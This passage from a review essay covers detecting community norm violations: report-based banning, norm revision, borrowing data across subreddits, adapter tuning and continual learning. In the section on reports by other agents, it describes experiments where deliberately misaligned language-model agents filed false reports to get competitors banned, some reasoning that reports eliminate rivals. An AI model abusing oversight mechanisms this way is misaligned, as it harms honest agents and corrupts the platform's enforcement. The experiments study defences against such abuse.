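Freitas dos Santos also concludes from the comments that explanations helped people understand which words led to a verdict and notice when they disagreed with it. That would be useful in a system that depends on corrections, but the study didn't measure whether explanations lead to more or better corrections. A more direct test would include some wrong verdicts and count how many people catch them with and without an explanation.

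### Reports by other agents

Reports can replace central monitoring in a community of software agents. A newcomer can treat a sanction as evidence of a norm, but a report is an accusation, and someone still has to check it. In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt published experiments in which language-model agents could have one another banned by reporting to a platform. A banned agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

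Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to be good and half bad. To create bad agents, the researchers either fine-tuned a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulated tasks, or gave it one of three prompts. The mildest prompt was an instruction to win at all costs, and the most explicit was an instruction to use reports as a weapon. The researchers tested these four methods in the marketing, chatbot and fishing settings, which made 12 combinations. They ran each combination with eight random seeds, for 15 rounds per simulation.

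At first, any report led to an immediate ban. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports without being trained to, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reports were a way to eliminate competitors.

In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because overfishing harms the reporter, whereas in marketing the loss of any competitor benefits the reporter. If they are right, a report is better evidence when the violation hurts the reporter than when the reporter gains from any ban. But incentives don't explain everything, since bad agents with even the mildest prompt filed many false reports in the fishing setting too.

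Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways to handle reports. The scores below measure how well each separated violators from compliant agents over a simulation. Random bans would score 1.

| Mechanism | Response to a report | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of all 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ban the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Ban the accused if a small language model confirms the violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
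| Backfire | Check as above, but ban the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Check once the reporters' combined reputation is high enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire had the best score in five of the 12 combinations. In all five, the bad agents had prompts that either suggested or demanded abusing reports, and they filed so many false reports that they got themselves banned. But Backfire punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate, repeated false reporting, and it did worse than random bans with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting.

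RepVote instead gives each agent a reputation of

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check on its own. After one failed report its reputation is 2/4, so it needs support from another reporter. The weakness is that an agent can offset false reports with true ones. One that alternates between them settles at a reputation of 0.5 and keeps its influence indefinitely.

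EscRepVote penalizes each further false report more heavily by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). With k = 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 2/6 and a second lowers it to 2/12. An agent that keeps mixing true and false reports loses its influence whatever the mix. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them it needed less checking than Checked. It is therefore the safest choice when nobody knows what kind of bad agent to expect.

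The reputation formula may still be too harsh for a community that lasts longer than 15 rounds. An honest agent that files one mistaken report for every ten correct ones would have a reputation of 12/16, or 0.75, after 11 reports. After 110 reports, its reputation would fall to 102/268, or 0.38, although the agent is as reliable as before. A permanent system would need to let old mistakes expire.

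Reputation also depends on what the checking model accepts. If members begin to object to a new kind of act while the model keeps applying the old standard, the first agents to report such acts will lose reputation and the system will start ignoring their reports. Ye and Steinhardt kept the norms fixed, so they didn't test this.

The mechanisms' scores also depend on the language model that judged violations. A more expensive model gave the same judgment on 81% to 89% of agents, and where the two differed, the cheaper model tended to miss violations. So some reports counted as false may have been accurate.

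### Whether the system met its goals

Labels can also come from an act's results, without anyone judging the act itself. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) use such labels to revise the norms of a simulated ten-kilometre highway. They label a vehicle's journey positive if its CO2 emissions never reached 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds, and negative otherwise. Their method, Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), treats these labels as ground truth and searches for a norm that prohibits the negative journeys and permits the positive ones.

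Each norm has a condition, a prohibited state and a deadline. For instance, a car that enters the second kilometre must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A car doing 80 km/h in the fourth kilometre violates this norm, but a truck at the same speed doesn't, because the norm covers only cars. DDNR can weaken the norm, perhaps by raising the limit to 80 km/h, or strengthen it, perhaps by including trucks. It can also alter the norm to prohibit some behaviour that was permitted and permit some that was prohibited. The algorithm builds candidate norms from conditions that occur in the recorded journeys, then picks the one whose results match the most labels. It doesn't require a perfect match, because even finding out whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast for every large case.

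DDNR changes what is prohibited, whereas an update to FeDAL changes the system's estimate of what members regard as a violation. Checking for violations under DDNR still only requires comparing speeds and positions with a formula. At the help desk, an updated detector might learn that volunteers now resent answers that take ten hours. A method like DDNR might instead find that people give up on their questions after six hours, and replace the 24-hour limit with a six-hour one that no volunteer had asked for. The new limit would be an imposed rule until the volunteers came to expect it of one another.

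Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. On average, the original norms matched 54% of the labels. Weakening raised this to 56%, strengthening to 75% and alteration to 78%. Choosing among the candidates at random gave 51% or 52%, so the improvement came from the selection step. The results for the new norms are somewhat inflated because they come from the same journeys that the algorithm used to choose each norm.

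Those journeys also took place under the old norm, which can lead to a revision in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 30 km/h along the whole highway. Every vehicle that obeys needs at least 20 minutes, so its journey is negative. DDNR's norms can set a maximum speed but not a minimum, so they can classify these slow journeys as violations only by prohibiting a speed the vehicles did reach, for example by lowering the limit to 20 km/h. The lower limit looks more accurate on the recorded data, but enforcing it would slow the traffic further. To catch this mistake, the designers would have to run the traffic again under the new limit and see whether more journeys met the goals.

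## Do examples from other communities help?

A new community has few labelled violations of its own, so its designers may want to borrow examples from older communities. They can do this in three ways. Pooling trains one classifier on all the examples together. Voting trains a classifier for each source community and counts how many would flag an act. Tuning trains a classifier on examples from a source community, then continues training it on examples from the target community, where the classifier will be used.

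### How far the communities must agree

Suppose ten forums each supply 1,000 comments that thank somebody. Nine forums leave 98% of these comments alone, while the tenth, which resembles Stack Overflow, removes 90% of them. A pooled classifier that doesn't know where a comment comes from learns a weighted average of the forums' standards:

p(y|X) = Σ_c p(c|X) · p_c(y|X)

In this formula, c is a community, p(c|X) is its share of the examples that look like X, and p_c(y|X) is how often it treats such an act as a violation. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 10.8%, so the pooled classifier allows thanks on every forum, including the tenth. Pooling works only if the target community agrees with the communities that supply most of the examples.

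Voting keeps the standards separate, but a simple majority would still allow the thanks by nine votes to one. It assumes that the target agrees with the majority, although designers can see the split and change how many votes a verdict needs. Tuning assumes much less, because the classifier only has to learn something useful from the source, such as how to recognise a thank-you. The target's own labels can then reverse the verdict, but somebody in the target community has to supply them.

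*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) sorts the norms of Reddit, whose communities are called subreddits, into three levels: macro norms shared by most of the site, meso norms shared by groups of subreddits, and micro norms specific to a single subreddit. Pooling and voting suit macro norms, but data from other communities won't reveal a micro norm, such as a ban on saying thanks.

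Bag of Communities, an early system announced by Georgia Tech (2017), judged posts using examples from nine other communities. Five of them, including the message board 4chan, were full of abuse, and four, including the heavily moderated MetaFilter, were supportive. The system treated a post as more likely to be abusive if it resembled posts on 4chan than if it resembled posts on MetaFilter. With no examples from the target community, it was correct about three quarters of the time. It treats whole communities as examples of good or bad conduct, which makes sense for detecting abuse but not for norms that a friendly community might routinely break.

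### Crossmod: a vote among subreddits

Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues (2019) built Crossmod, a voting system to help Reddit's volunteer moderators. They interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the limits of their existing tools, then trained an ensemble of classifiers on a large record of past moderation decisions.

Two of the same researchers explain this kind of vote in a companion work, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019). They trained one classifier for each of 100 subreddits. Given any comment, each classifier predicts whether that subreddit's moderators would remove it if somebody posted it there. The agreement score is the number of classifiers that predict removal:

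A(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₁₀₀(x)

where each f is 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep". A system can flag a comment when A(x) reaches some threshold k. A high k restricts it to violations that nearly every subreddit would punish. A low k finds more of what the target forbids, but also more of what only other subreddits forbid.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes a later use of the same idea, with 97 classifiers and a threshold of 80 votes. The researchers chose what they considered a low threshold to miss as few violations as possible, and had people check every flagged comment. These classifiers probably flag comments rather freely, since four fifths of the votes counted as a low threshold.

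Voting cancels out errors only if the classifiers make different ones. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested 60 subreddit classifiers on 50 generated harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. Sixteen classifiers flagged all 50. A harmless remark about a moderator would therefore start with 16 votes against it. Only 15 more votes would flag it under a simple majority, but a threshold of 48 would require 32 more from the remaining 44 classifiers.

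Crossmod's creators tested it by simulating live conversations from two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed comments it had scored. Its accuracy was 86% and its recall was over 87.5%. The moderators would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged.

That precision probably wouldn't hold in ordinary use. If all three figures describe the same comments, misses and false alarms together come to about 0.17 per violation, so an error rate of 14% means that roughly 83% of the reviewed comments were violations. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that around 5% of comments in popular subreddits are antisocial, and precision would be lower with violations that rare.

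Of the flagged comments that the moderators would have removed, 98.3% were still online. Either Reddit's moderators miss many violations, or they judge more strictly in a study than in their daily work. Either way, a classifier trained on past decisions learns from many comments that are labeled acceptable only because nobody removed them.

Crossmod did find users. According to a talk abstract from the University of Illinois, a Reddit community with over 14 million members adopted it.

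### Does voting beat pooling?

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, compared the two methods directly. They fine-tuned a separate language model, which they call an expert, for each of seven subreddits, using 10,000 comments per subreddit. They also fine-tuned a single model on all the data. They then tested the experts and the single model on 30 other subreddits, using test sets in which moderators had removed half of the comments.

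The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A majority vote among the experts scored 0.72, while the best pooled model scored 0.656. Goyal and colleagues also trained five experts on types of violation, such as incivility and spam, instead of on subreddits. The best version scored 0.67. These experts performed much more evenly across the 30 targets, which the researchers consider a strength.

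The baseline for all of these scores is a detector that flags everything. On a balanced set, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. The counts below follow from the average precision and recall that Goyal and colleagues report for experts built on Llama, a small open model.

| Per 100 comments, 50 of them removed by moderators | Removed comments flagged | Kept comments flagged | F1 |
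|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Experts on violation types | 40 | 35 | 0.64 |
| Experts on subreddits | 37 | 21 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, without fine-tuning | 19 | 4 | 0.52 |

The violation-type experts perform evenly largely because they flag three quarters of all comments. They classify about 55% of comments correctly, compared with 65% for both the subreddit experts and GPT-4o. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed, has the lowest F1 because it flags so few comments. The winning majority vote, which uses experts built on Mistral, another small model, does better than flagging every comment would, so it has learned something that transfers. The pooled model's score of 0.656 is harder to interpret because either cautious or indiscriminate flagging could produce it.

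Goyal and colleagues also tested more realistic proportions, with violations making up only 5% or 10% of the comments. They used only the two subreddits where the experts had done best and worst. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random violation above a random acceptable comment. With 5% violations, the Mistral vote scored 0.90 on the easier subreddit and 0.71 on the harder one, while the pooled model scored 0.85 and 0.66.

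Oddly, the pooled model trails by exactly 0.05 in all 16 AUC comparisons. Its score on the same test also changes with how the experts combine their votes (0.85 versus 0.71), even though a single model has no votes to combine. Until someone reproduces these results, the balanced test is the main evidence for voting.

How the votes are counted also matters. One method weights each expert's vote by how closely the comment resembles that expert's subreddit, and removes the comment if the total weight for removal exceeds 0.5. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and only the expert with the largest weight votes to keep the comment. The weight for removal is 0.4, so the comment stays, while a plain majority would remove it. When a classifier assigned the weights, a single expert decided about 70% of cases. Plain majorities did better with the subreddit experts, so it seems wiser to use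 votes from several communities than to rely on the one that looks most similar.

### Choosing a source

If resemblance were a good guide, a new community could use examples from the community most like it. Zhan and colleagues tested this with 15 subreddits by fine-tuning a separate model on each and applying it to the other 14 without further tuning. The test sets were again balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

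| Target subreddit | Average accuracy of borrowed models | Best accuracy | Source of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 58% | 65% | r/science, r/history |
| r/IAmA (question-and-answer sessions) | 63.7% | 75% | r/politics |
| r/movies | 68.6% | 80% | r/aww (cute animals), r/nba |

The best sources of examples for the films subreddit were subreddits about cute animals and basketball, which are harder to predict than one science forum helping another. Zhan and colleagues tested whether transfer worked better between subreddits with similar sizes, descriptions or rules. Only four of their 135 tests (15 targets, three models and three kinds of similarity) showed a significant positive correlation, while chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that topic and rules may play some role, but these results give little reason to think so. However,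 each test had only 14 data points, so it could have missed a moderate correlation.

The borrowed models also received the source's rules in their instructions, because the researchers assumed that the target's rules were unknown. Most new communities have at least a short list of rules, so the study may understate how much borrowing can help them.

A community's own data isn't always the best to train on. On r/AskReddit, two of the three kinds of model did worse when trained on the subreddit's own comments than when trained on comments from any of ten other subreddits. Perhaps r/AskReddit's moderators are less consistent, or its comments are more varied.

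Since resemblance between communities predicts so little, it makes sense to test several borrowed models on a sample of the target community's own comments. With 400 labelled comments, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is precise enough to tell a very good source from a poor one. However, the community could also use those labelled comments for tuning.

### Tuning one adapter per class

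Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation*, developed a framework for tuning with little data. CAL keeps the language model DistilBERT fixed and trains adapters, small networks that sit between its layers. DistilBERT represents each word or word fragment as 768 numbers, h. An adapter compresses them to 48, sets any negative results to zero, expands the rest to 768 again and adds them to the original:

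h′ = h + U · max(0, D · h)

Training changes only the matrices D and U, which hold 73,728 numbers between them. Adapters usually add up to about 3% of the size of the full model, so training them is fast and needs less data.

Every class of violation has its own adapter. For each class, CAL goes through these steps:

1. Collect the edits that members have assigned to the class, for instance racism.
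2. Draw an equal number at random from the other classes of violation.
3. If this gives fewer than 256 edits, fill the block with altered copies of known violations, made by swapping in synonyms or deleting random words. Ask members to label the copies, because deleting a word can remove the violation.
4. Load the adapter for this class from the source community or the previous round. If the class is new, create an adapter.
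5. Train the adapter on the block, with 12 passes over the data.
6. Add up how relevant each word was to the verdicts, using Integrated Gradients, to show how the community's view differs from the source's.

Because the adapters are separate, adding a class leaves the existing ones unchanged.

For rare classes, most of the training examples are altered copies. The Wikipedia data contain 32 racist edits, of which about 26 are available for training in each round of testing. Together with 26 edits from other classes, they fill 52 of the 256 places in a block, and altered copies have to fill the other 204. For a class that the model has already learned, CAL alters only edits that the previous version of the model detected, so the copies add variety only to the kinds of violation that the model already recognises.

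Step 2 also limits an adapter because it includes no harmless edits as training examples. The adapter learns only to tell racism from other hate speech. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues intend CAL to stop violations before they reach the community, but a working system would first need another detector to separate hate speech from ordinary edits.

### How much the source data helped

Some of the source data came from conversations among software engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rest came from ConvAbuse, which contains abuse that people directed at chatbots, and DynamicGenerated, which consists of hate speech that people and machine learning models produced for research. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues treat each dataset as a community, but only the Slack engineers are a community in the ordinary sense. DynamicGenerated, for example, has no members, so its labels can't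 reflect a view that members share.

The target was the set of 639 hateful Wikipedia edits that the researchers also used for LaMAL. They compared three adapters: one trained only on the source, one trained on the source and then on Wikipedia, and one trained only on Wikipedia.

Each F1 score appears to be the average of two, one for edits that belong to the class and one for edits that don't. Several are lower than both the precision and the recall, which can't happen with an F1 for a single class. The last column gives the average F1 that an adapter would get by always answering "no".

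| Class | Source and number of examples | Source only | Source, then target | Target only | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Slack, 349 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Insult and ableism | ConvAbuse, 273 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Sexual harassment | ConvAbuse, 456 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Racism | DynamicGenerated, 512 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | DynamicGenerated, 512 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
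| Misogyny | DynamicGenerated, 512 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Tuning after training on the source gave the best score in every class, but the benefit varied widely. For sexual harassment, the largest class, the source added almost nothing. Misogyny gained by far the most, and the last column helps explain why. Without source data, the misogyny adapter scored about the same as one that never detects misogyny, so the source examples turned a useless adapter into a fairly good one. The number of target examples doesn't fully explain the differences, since insult and ableism, the second-largest class, gained more than twice as much as swearing.

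Freitas dos Santos and colleagues state that training on source data and then tuning on the target is significantly better than training on the target alone, except for sexual harassment and the precision for racism. Their table of p-values shows two more exceptions at the 0.05 level, recall for swearing (p = 0.0645) and F1 for racism (p = 0.084), which leaves 12 of the 18 comparisons significant. On F1, the benefit is significant for four of the six classes, but only three remain significant after correcting for six comparisons: insult and ableism, attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, and misogyny.

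For those three, the evidence is fairly consistent. The researchers split the data in ten ways, and a p-value of 0.002 is the lowest their test can give with ten pairs, which means the adapter with source data did better on all ten splits. But the splits reuse the same 639 edits, so they aren't ten independent experiments, and the p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

For racism, the source data raised average recall from 0.77 to 0.98. Average precision fell from 0.87 to 0.83, but this difference isn't significant. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in precision to the small number of examples and to differences between the groups attacked in the source data and those attacked on Wikipedia.

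Some of the benefit may also come from extra training rather than from the source community's view of violations. The tuned adapters had already been trained on several hundred source examples before they were trained on Wikipedia, whereas the target-only adapters had no earlier training. Training the target-only adapters for longer would help test this, as would starting from an adapter trained on a different class. If an adapter for swearing worked just as well as a starting point for misogyny, the benefit would have little to do with a shared idea of misogyny.

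### Why the untuned adapters failed

The source-only adapters for swearing and for attacks on LGBTQIA+ people scored below "always no". The word relevance scores suggest that this happened because the source and target data categorise offensive words differently. In the adapter trained on Slack, words about sex and homosexuality counted strongly towards swearing, because the Slack data included such material under that label. In the Wikipedia data, edits with these words often belong to sexual harassment or to attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, so the adapter recognised the words as offensive but wrongly labelled many of the edits as swearing.

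Tuning changed those associations. In the adapter for attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, the word "gay" gained relevance while general sexual vocabulary lost it. In the racism adapter, a racial slur and the names of religious groups gained relevance, while swear words and toilet words lost it. The change is clearest in one Wikipedia edit, whose sexual words pushed the first adapter towards calling it an attack on LGBTQIA+ people before tuning and away from that verdict afterwards.

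The word lists are weaker evidence because summed scores tend to be higher for common words, and a word may be more common in the Wikipedia edits than in the source. Dividing each word's total by the number of times it occurs would separate the effect of frequency from that of the word itself.

The failure may have another cause. The Slack data contained only examples of swearing, so the contrasting examples for that adapter had to come from somewhere else. If they came from the other datasets, the adapter could have learned to recognise how software engineers talk, which would not help on Wikipedia.

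The mismatch also shows that a shared label doesn't guarantee that an adapter will transfer well. Slack and Wikipedia both had a class called "swearing", so anyone comparing their lists of norms would have expected good transfer. Testing the borrowed adapter on a few dozen labelled Wikipedia edits before relying on it would probably have exposed the problem.

### Transfers that nobody tried

The researchers transferred each CAL adapter only once, from a source dataset to Wikipedia. A real system might move through several communities in turn, and the experiments don't show whether the benefit would grow, level off or become a handicap. The researchers also didn't retest the tuned adapters on the source datasets. Tuning changes the source adapter's weights, so an operator who still serves the source community should keep a copy of the original.

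Each class also had exactly one source. If Slack and ConvAbuse had both supplied insults but labeled friendly teasing differently, CAL would have had to train one adapter on contradictory labels. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues propose to handle such cases with AdapterFusion, which trains a separate adapter for each source and then learns how to combine them. This would combine voting and tuning by using the target's own labels to set each source's weight.

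## Can a system learn new settings without losing the old ones?

A detector that takes on a new setting should keep its old examples, because they are still right for the old setting. If a community changes its view, however, the labels on the old examples become wrong, and the detector should discard those examples.

The help desk could face either. It might shorten the general queue's response limit from 24 hours to eight, even though last year's ten-hour answers are labeled "acceptable". Or it might keep the 24-hour limit there and open the security queue from the earlier example, where members expect an answer within an hour.

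| Detector | General limit drops to 8 hours | Security queue opens with a 1-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discards old answers | Flags ten-hour answers, correctly | Flags two-hour answers in the general queue, wrongly |
| Trains on equal numbers of old and new answers | Gets contradictory labels for ten-hour answers | Can judge both queues correctly |

FeDAL belongs in the first row because it discards each block of edits after training. The second row applies only if the record includes the queue's name. Otherwise, two-hour answers appear with both labels, and no amount of old data will resolve the contradiction.

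If the record does name the queue, a detector can keep all its examples and give recent ones far more weight, as in the full retraining that Freitas dos Santos tested. New ten-hour answers then outweigh the old ones, while old two-hour answers in the general queue have no newer examples to outweigh them. But this requires storing all the data and retraining from scratch, which incremental learning is meant to avoid.

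### Measuring forgetting

Let a(t, i) be a detector's accuracy on setting i after it has trained on settings 1 to t in order. After T settings, its average accuracy is

A = (1/T) · Σ_{i=1..T} a(T, i)

and its forgetting is the average accuracy it has lost on each earlier setting since learning it:

F = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ_{i=1..T−1} [a(i, i) − a(T, i)]

Suppose the help desk adds a security queue and then a live chat:

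| Accuracy after training on | General queue | Security queue | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General queue | 90% | | |
| Security queue | 70% | 92% | |
| Live chat | 60% | 80% | 94% |

The average accuracy is (60 + 80 + 94)/3, or 78%. Forgetting is [(90 − 60) + (92 − 80)]/2, or 21 points. Both figures are needed because a detector that scored 78% on every queue throughout would have the same average but no forgetting. Low forgetting doesn't by itself show that a detector works well, since one that never learns anything would also show no forgetting.

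Both measures also assume that the old test labels are still right. If the general queue's limit had become stricter in the meantime, a detector that followed the change would lose accuracy on the old test, and the formula would count this as forgetting. The robot and hate-speech experiments below keep their labels fixed, so they can show that a remedy preserves old knowledge, but not that it lets a system discard an obsolete norm.

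### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier settings into the new training data. The operator has to keep those examples, which may include private conversations or abuse that the community wanted deleted. If the store is small, the network may also memorise its few examples instead of learning the general pattern.

A system can avoid storing real examples by training a second network to generate artificial ones. The detector labels these itself, so it trains on its own earlier mistakes. If people change their minds about what counts as a violation, replaying either real or generated examples keeps training the detector on the old norm until somebody relabels or removes them.

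Another remedy leaves the old data behind and restricts how far the network's weights can move. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the error on the new data:

J(θ) = J_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i after training on the previous setting. F_i, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much that weight mattered in that setting, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered little can move freely.

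The penalty fails when both settings depend on the same weight, as in a detector whose only weight, θ, is its time limit in hours. Training on the old setting left θ at 24, and the error on the new one is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at one hour. If λF is 1, the best compromise is 12.5 hours, which is wrong for both settings. If λF is 9, the limit only falls to 21.7 hours. The penalty works when the network has spare weights that can represent the new setting separately. However, it slows learning after a real change of view, because it protects the weights that need to change.

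Separate modules avoid the compromise. In CAL, for example, training one adapter doesn't change the others. But the model grows with every setting, and somebody must tell the system which module to use for each act. If the modules share nothing, training one also can't improve another.

Finally, a system can leave the model unchanged and keep what it learns in an external memory of rules or past cases. Adding a rule doesn't overwrite the others, and a person can read the rules and delete obsolete ones. But every verdict depends on finding the right entry, and a rule drawn from one case may be too broad.

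### Robots that learn when an action is appropriate

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Mind Your Manners!*, tested a form of weight protection on 1,000 simulated living-room scenes. The robot worked within a circle around it in some scenes and in the direction of an arrow in the others. Crowd workers rated eight actions for each kind of scene, making 16 action-scene pairs, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Seven actions, including vacuuming and carrying warm food, appeared in both kinds, while starting a conversation appeared only with the arrow. The networks learned all 16 pairs together, in two steps of eight (circle, then arrow), or one at a time.

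The protected network was Bayesian, meaning it stored a mean and a spread for each weight. It multiplied the learning rate for each mean by the spread, so weights that had a small spread after earlier training changed slowly. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical distance between predicted and actual ratings.

| RMSE, in rating points | All at once | Two steps | Sixteen steps |
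|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no protection | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian network, protected in the stepwise runs | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Learning in two steps increased the ordinary network's error mainly on the eight actions it learned first. Its error on those averaged 0.71, compared with 0.45 when it learned everything together. On the eight it learned last, its error averaged 0.49, compared with 0.48 when it learned everything together. The protected network's errors on the two halves were nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.52.

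This is decent evidence that protection helps, but the protected and unprotected networks were also of different types, and without an unprotected Bayesian network the two effects can't be separated. The 16-step runs had only an eighth as much training data per action, so some of their extra error was not due to forgetting, as Tjomsland and colleagues acknowledge. The task was also fairly easy, because the room never changed and each action had its own outputs, so a new label never contradicted an old one.

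*Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (Churamani, Checker and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to several simulated robots that learn from one another. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and shares network weights instead of images. With the paper's method, FedLGR, the robots share only the layers that extract features from a scene. Each robot keeps its own final layers and a generator that replays artificial features from the earlier task. The two tasks were again the circle and the arrow. The ten baselines combined five protections against forgetting (four weight penalties, including EWC, and stored replay) with two ways of sharing weights.

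| After both tasks | FedLGR: RMSE | Best baseline: RMSE | FedLGR: correlation | Best baseline: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Two robots, with extra altered images | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ten robots | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Ten robots, with extra altered images | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

FedLGR's predictions had the highest correlation with human ratings in every evaluation, sometimes only slightly. With two robots, however, half of the baselines had a lower error, although Churamani and colleagues describe FedLGR as the best method across all evaluations. FedLGR's predictions therefore rose and fell with people's judgements but could be too high or too low overall. That would matter for a robot that acts only when the predicted rating passes a fixed cut-off.

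Weight penalties could also fail outright. With ten robots, no altered images and only the feature layers shared, all four penalty methods had errors of about 3 points, while a robot that always predicted the middle rating could never be off by more than 2. Churamani and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data per robot. The scores after the second task cover both tasks together, so they don't show how much any method forgot.

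A robot that moves between rooms faces a problem closer to the help desk's. Vacuuming may be fine in a living room full of people but disruptive in a meeting. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a simulated home, then on two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. The network has two branches, one for the room with the people masked out and one for the people alone. It keeps 60 scenes for replay, 5% of the training set, divided about equally among the settings it has been trained on so far.

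| Training of the two-branch network | RMSE | Rise in error on earlier settings |
|---|---|---|
| Each new setting alone | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| New setting plus replay | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| All settings together | 0.76 | |

Replay removed about three quarters of the forgetting. A loss of 0.08 on a five-point scale matters because the usable range of this measure is narrow. A small vision-language model with no training on these scenes had an error of 0.86, even though its predictions correlated negatively with people's ratings. Training on all settings together lowered that error by only 0.10. The order of the settings mattered little, with errors between 0.78 and 0.80 across five sequences.

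Karpinski and colleagues also ran FedLGR on the six settings. Its error was 2.09 and its correlation with human ratings was about zero. They had to adapt the method to the new problem, which may partly explain the poor results, but doing well in one living room evidently doesn't guarantee similar performance elsewhere.

### Fifteen kinds of hate speech

In *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a longer sequence of much less similar tasks. They divided an existing dataset of posts from the Twitter accounts of 42 hate groups into 15 tasks by ideology, such as anti-Muslim or neo-Nazi, and ordered the tasks by the date of each ideology's first tweet. For each tweet, the model had to identify which of the groups seen so far had posted it. The model never had to distinguish violations from acceptable tweets, and its labels couldn't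 become obsolete, because who posted a tweet doesn't depend on a community's opinion.

The table gives the average micro-F1 on the tasks so far, which here is roughly the share of tweets the model attributes correctly. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores 100 tweets per task and blocks updates that would increase the error on them. The other two memory methods store 1,000 tweets in total.

| Average micro-F1 | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks | After 15 tasks |
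|---|---|---|---|
| Each new task alone | 16.4% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| EWC | 20.4% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| GEM | 31.0% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Replay of random tweets | 44.4% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 49.8% | 47.3% | 44.6% |
| All tasks together | 67.1% | 37.2% | 38.6% |

Without protection against forgetting, the model scored zero on the first four tasks after training on the fifth, so its average of 16.4% came entirely from a score of about 82% on the fifth. Switching to BERT, a larger model already trained on general text, didn't help.

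EWC barely improved on this. Qian and colleagues point out that it suits sequences of similar tasks, while these ideologies share few topic words and the vocabulary changes abruptly between them. Random replay worked at first, but its memory became too small as tasks accumulated. With 15 tasks, a memory of 1,000 tweets holds only about 67 of each task's 5,000 training tweets.

Their own method picks typical tweets for the memory and stores how the model represented each one at the time. It then penalizes the model if those representations drift during later training. Picking typical tweets without the new way of representing them scored 11.3% after 15 tasks, worse than random replay. Using that representation with randomly chosen tweets scored 30.9%.

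The method even beat training on all tasks together. Qian and colleagues explain that a model trained in sequence always does well on the task it has just learned, which raises its average. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in the ten-task average was 10.1 points, and one task can add at most 10.

These results are less encouraging for detecting norm violations than they look. Macro-F1, which counts every group equally, was only 5.1% after 15 tasks, so the model mostly retained the groups that tweet a lot. Rare classes are often the ones communities most need to detect. The model's score on its first task also fell almost to zero, whichever ideology came first. Qian and colleagues suspect the model had seen too little text at that stage to form useful representations, and suggest training it on a large collection of tweets beforehand.

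### Monitors that revise their own checks

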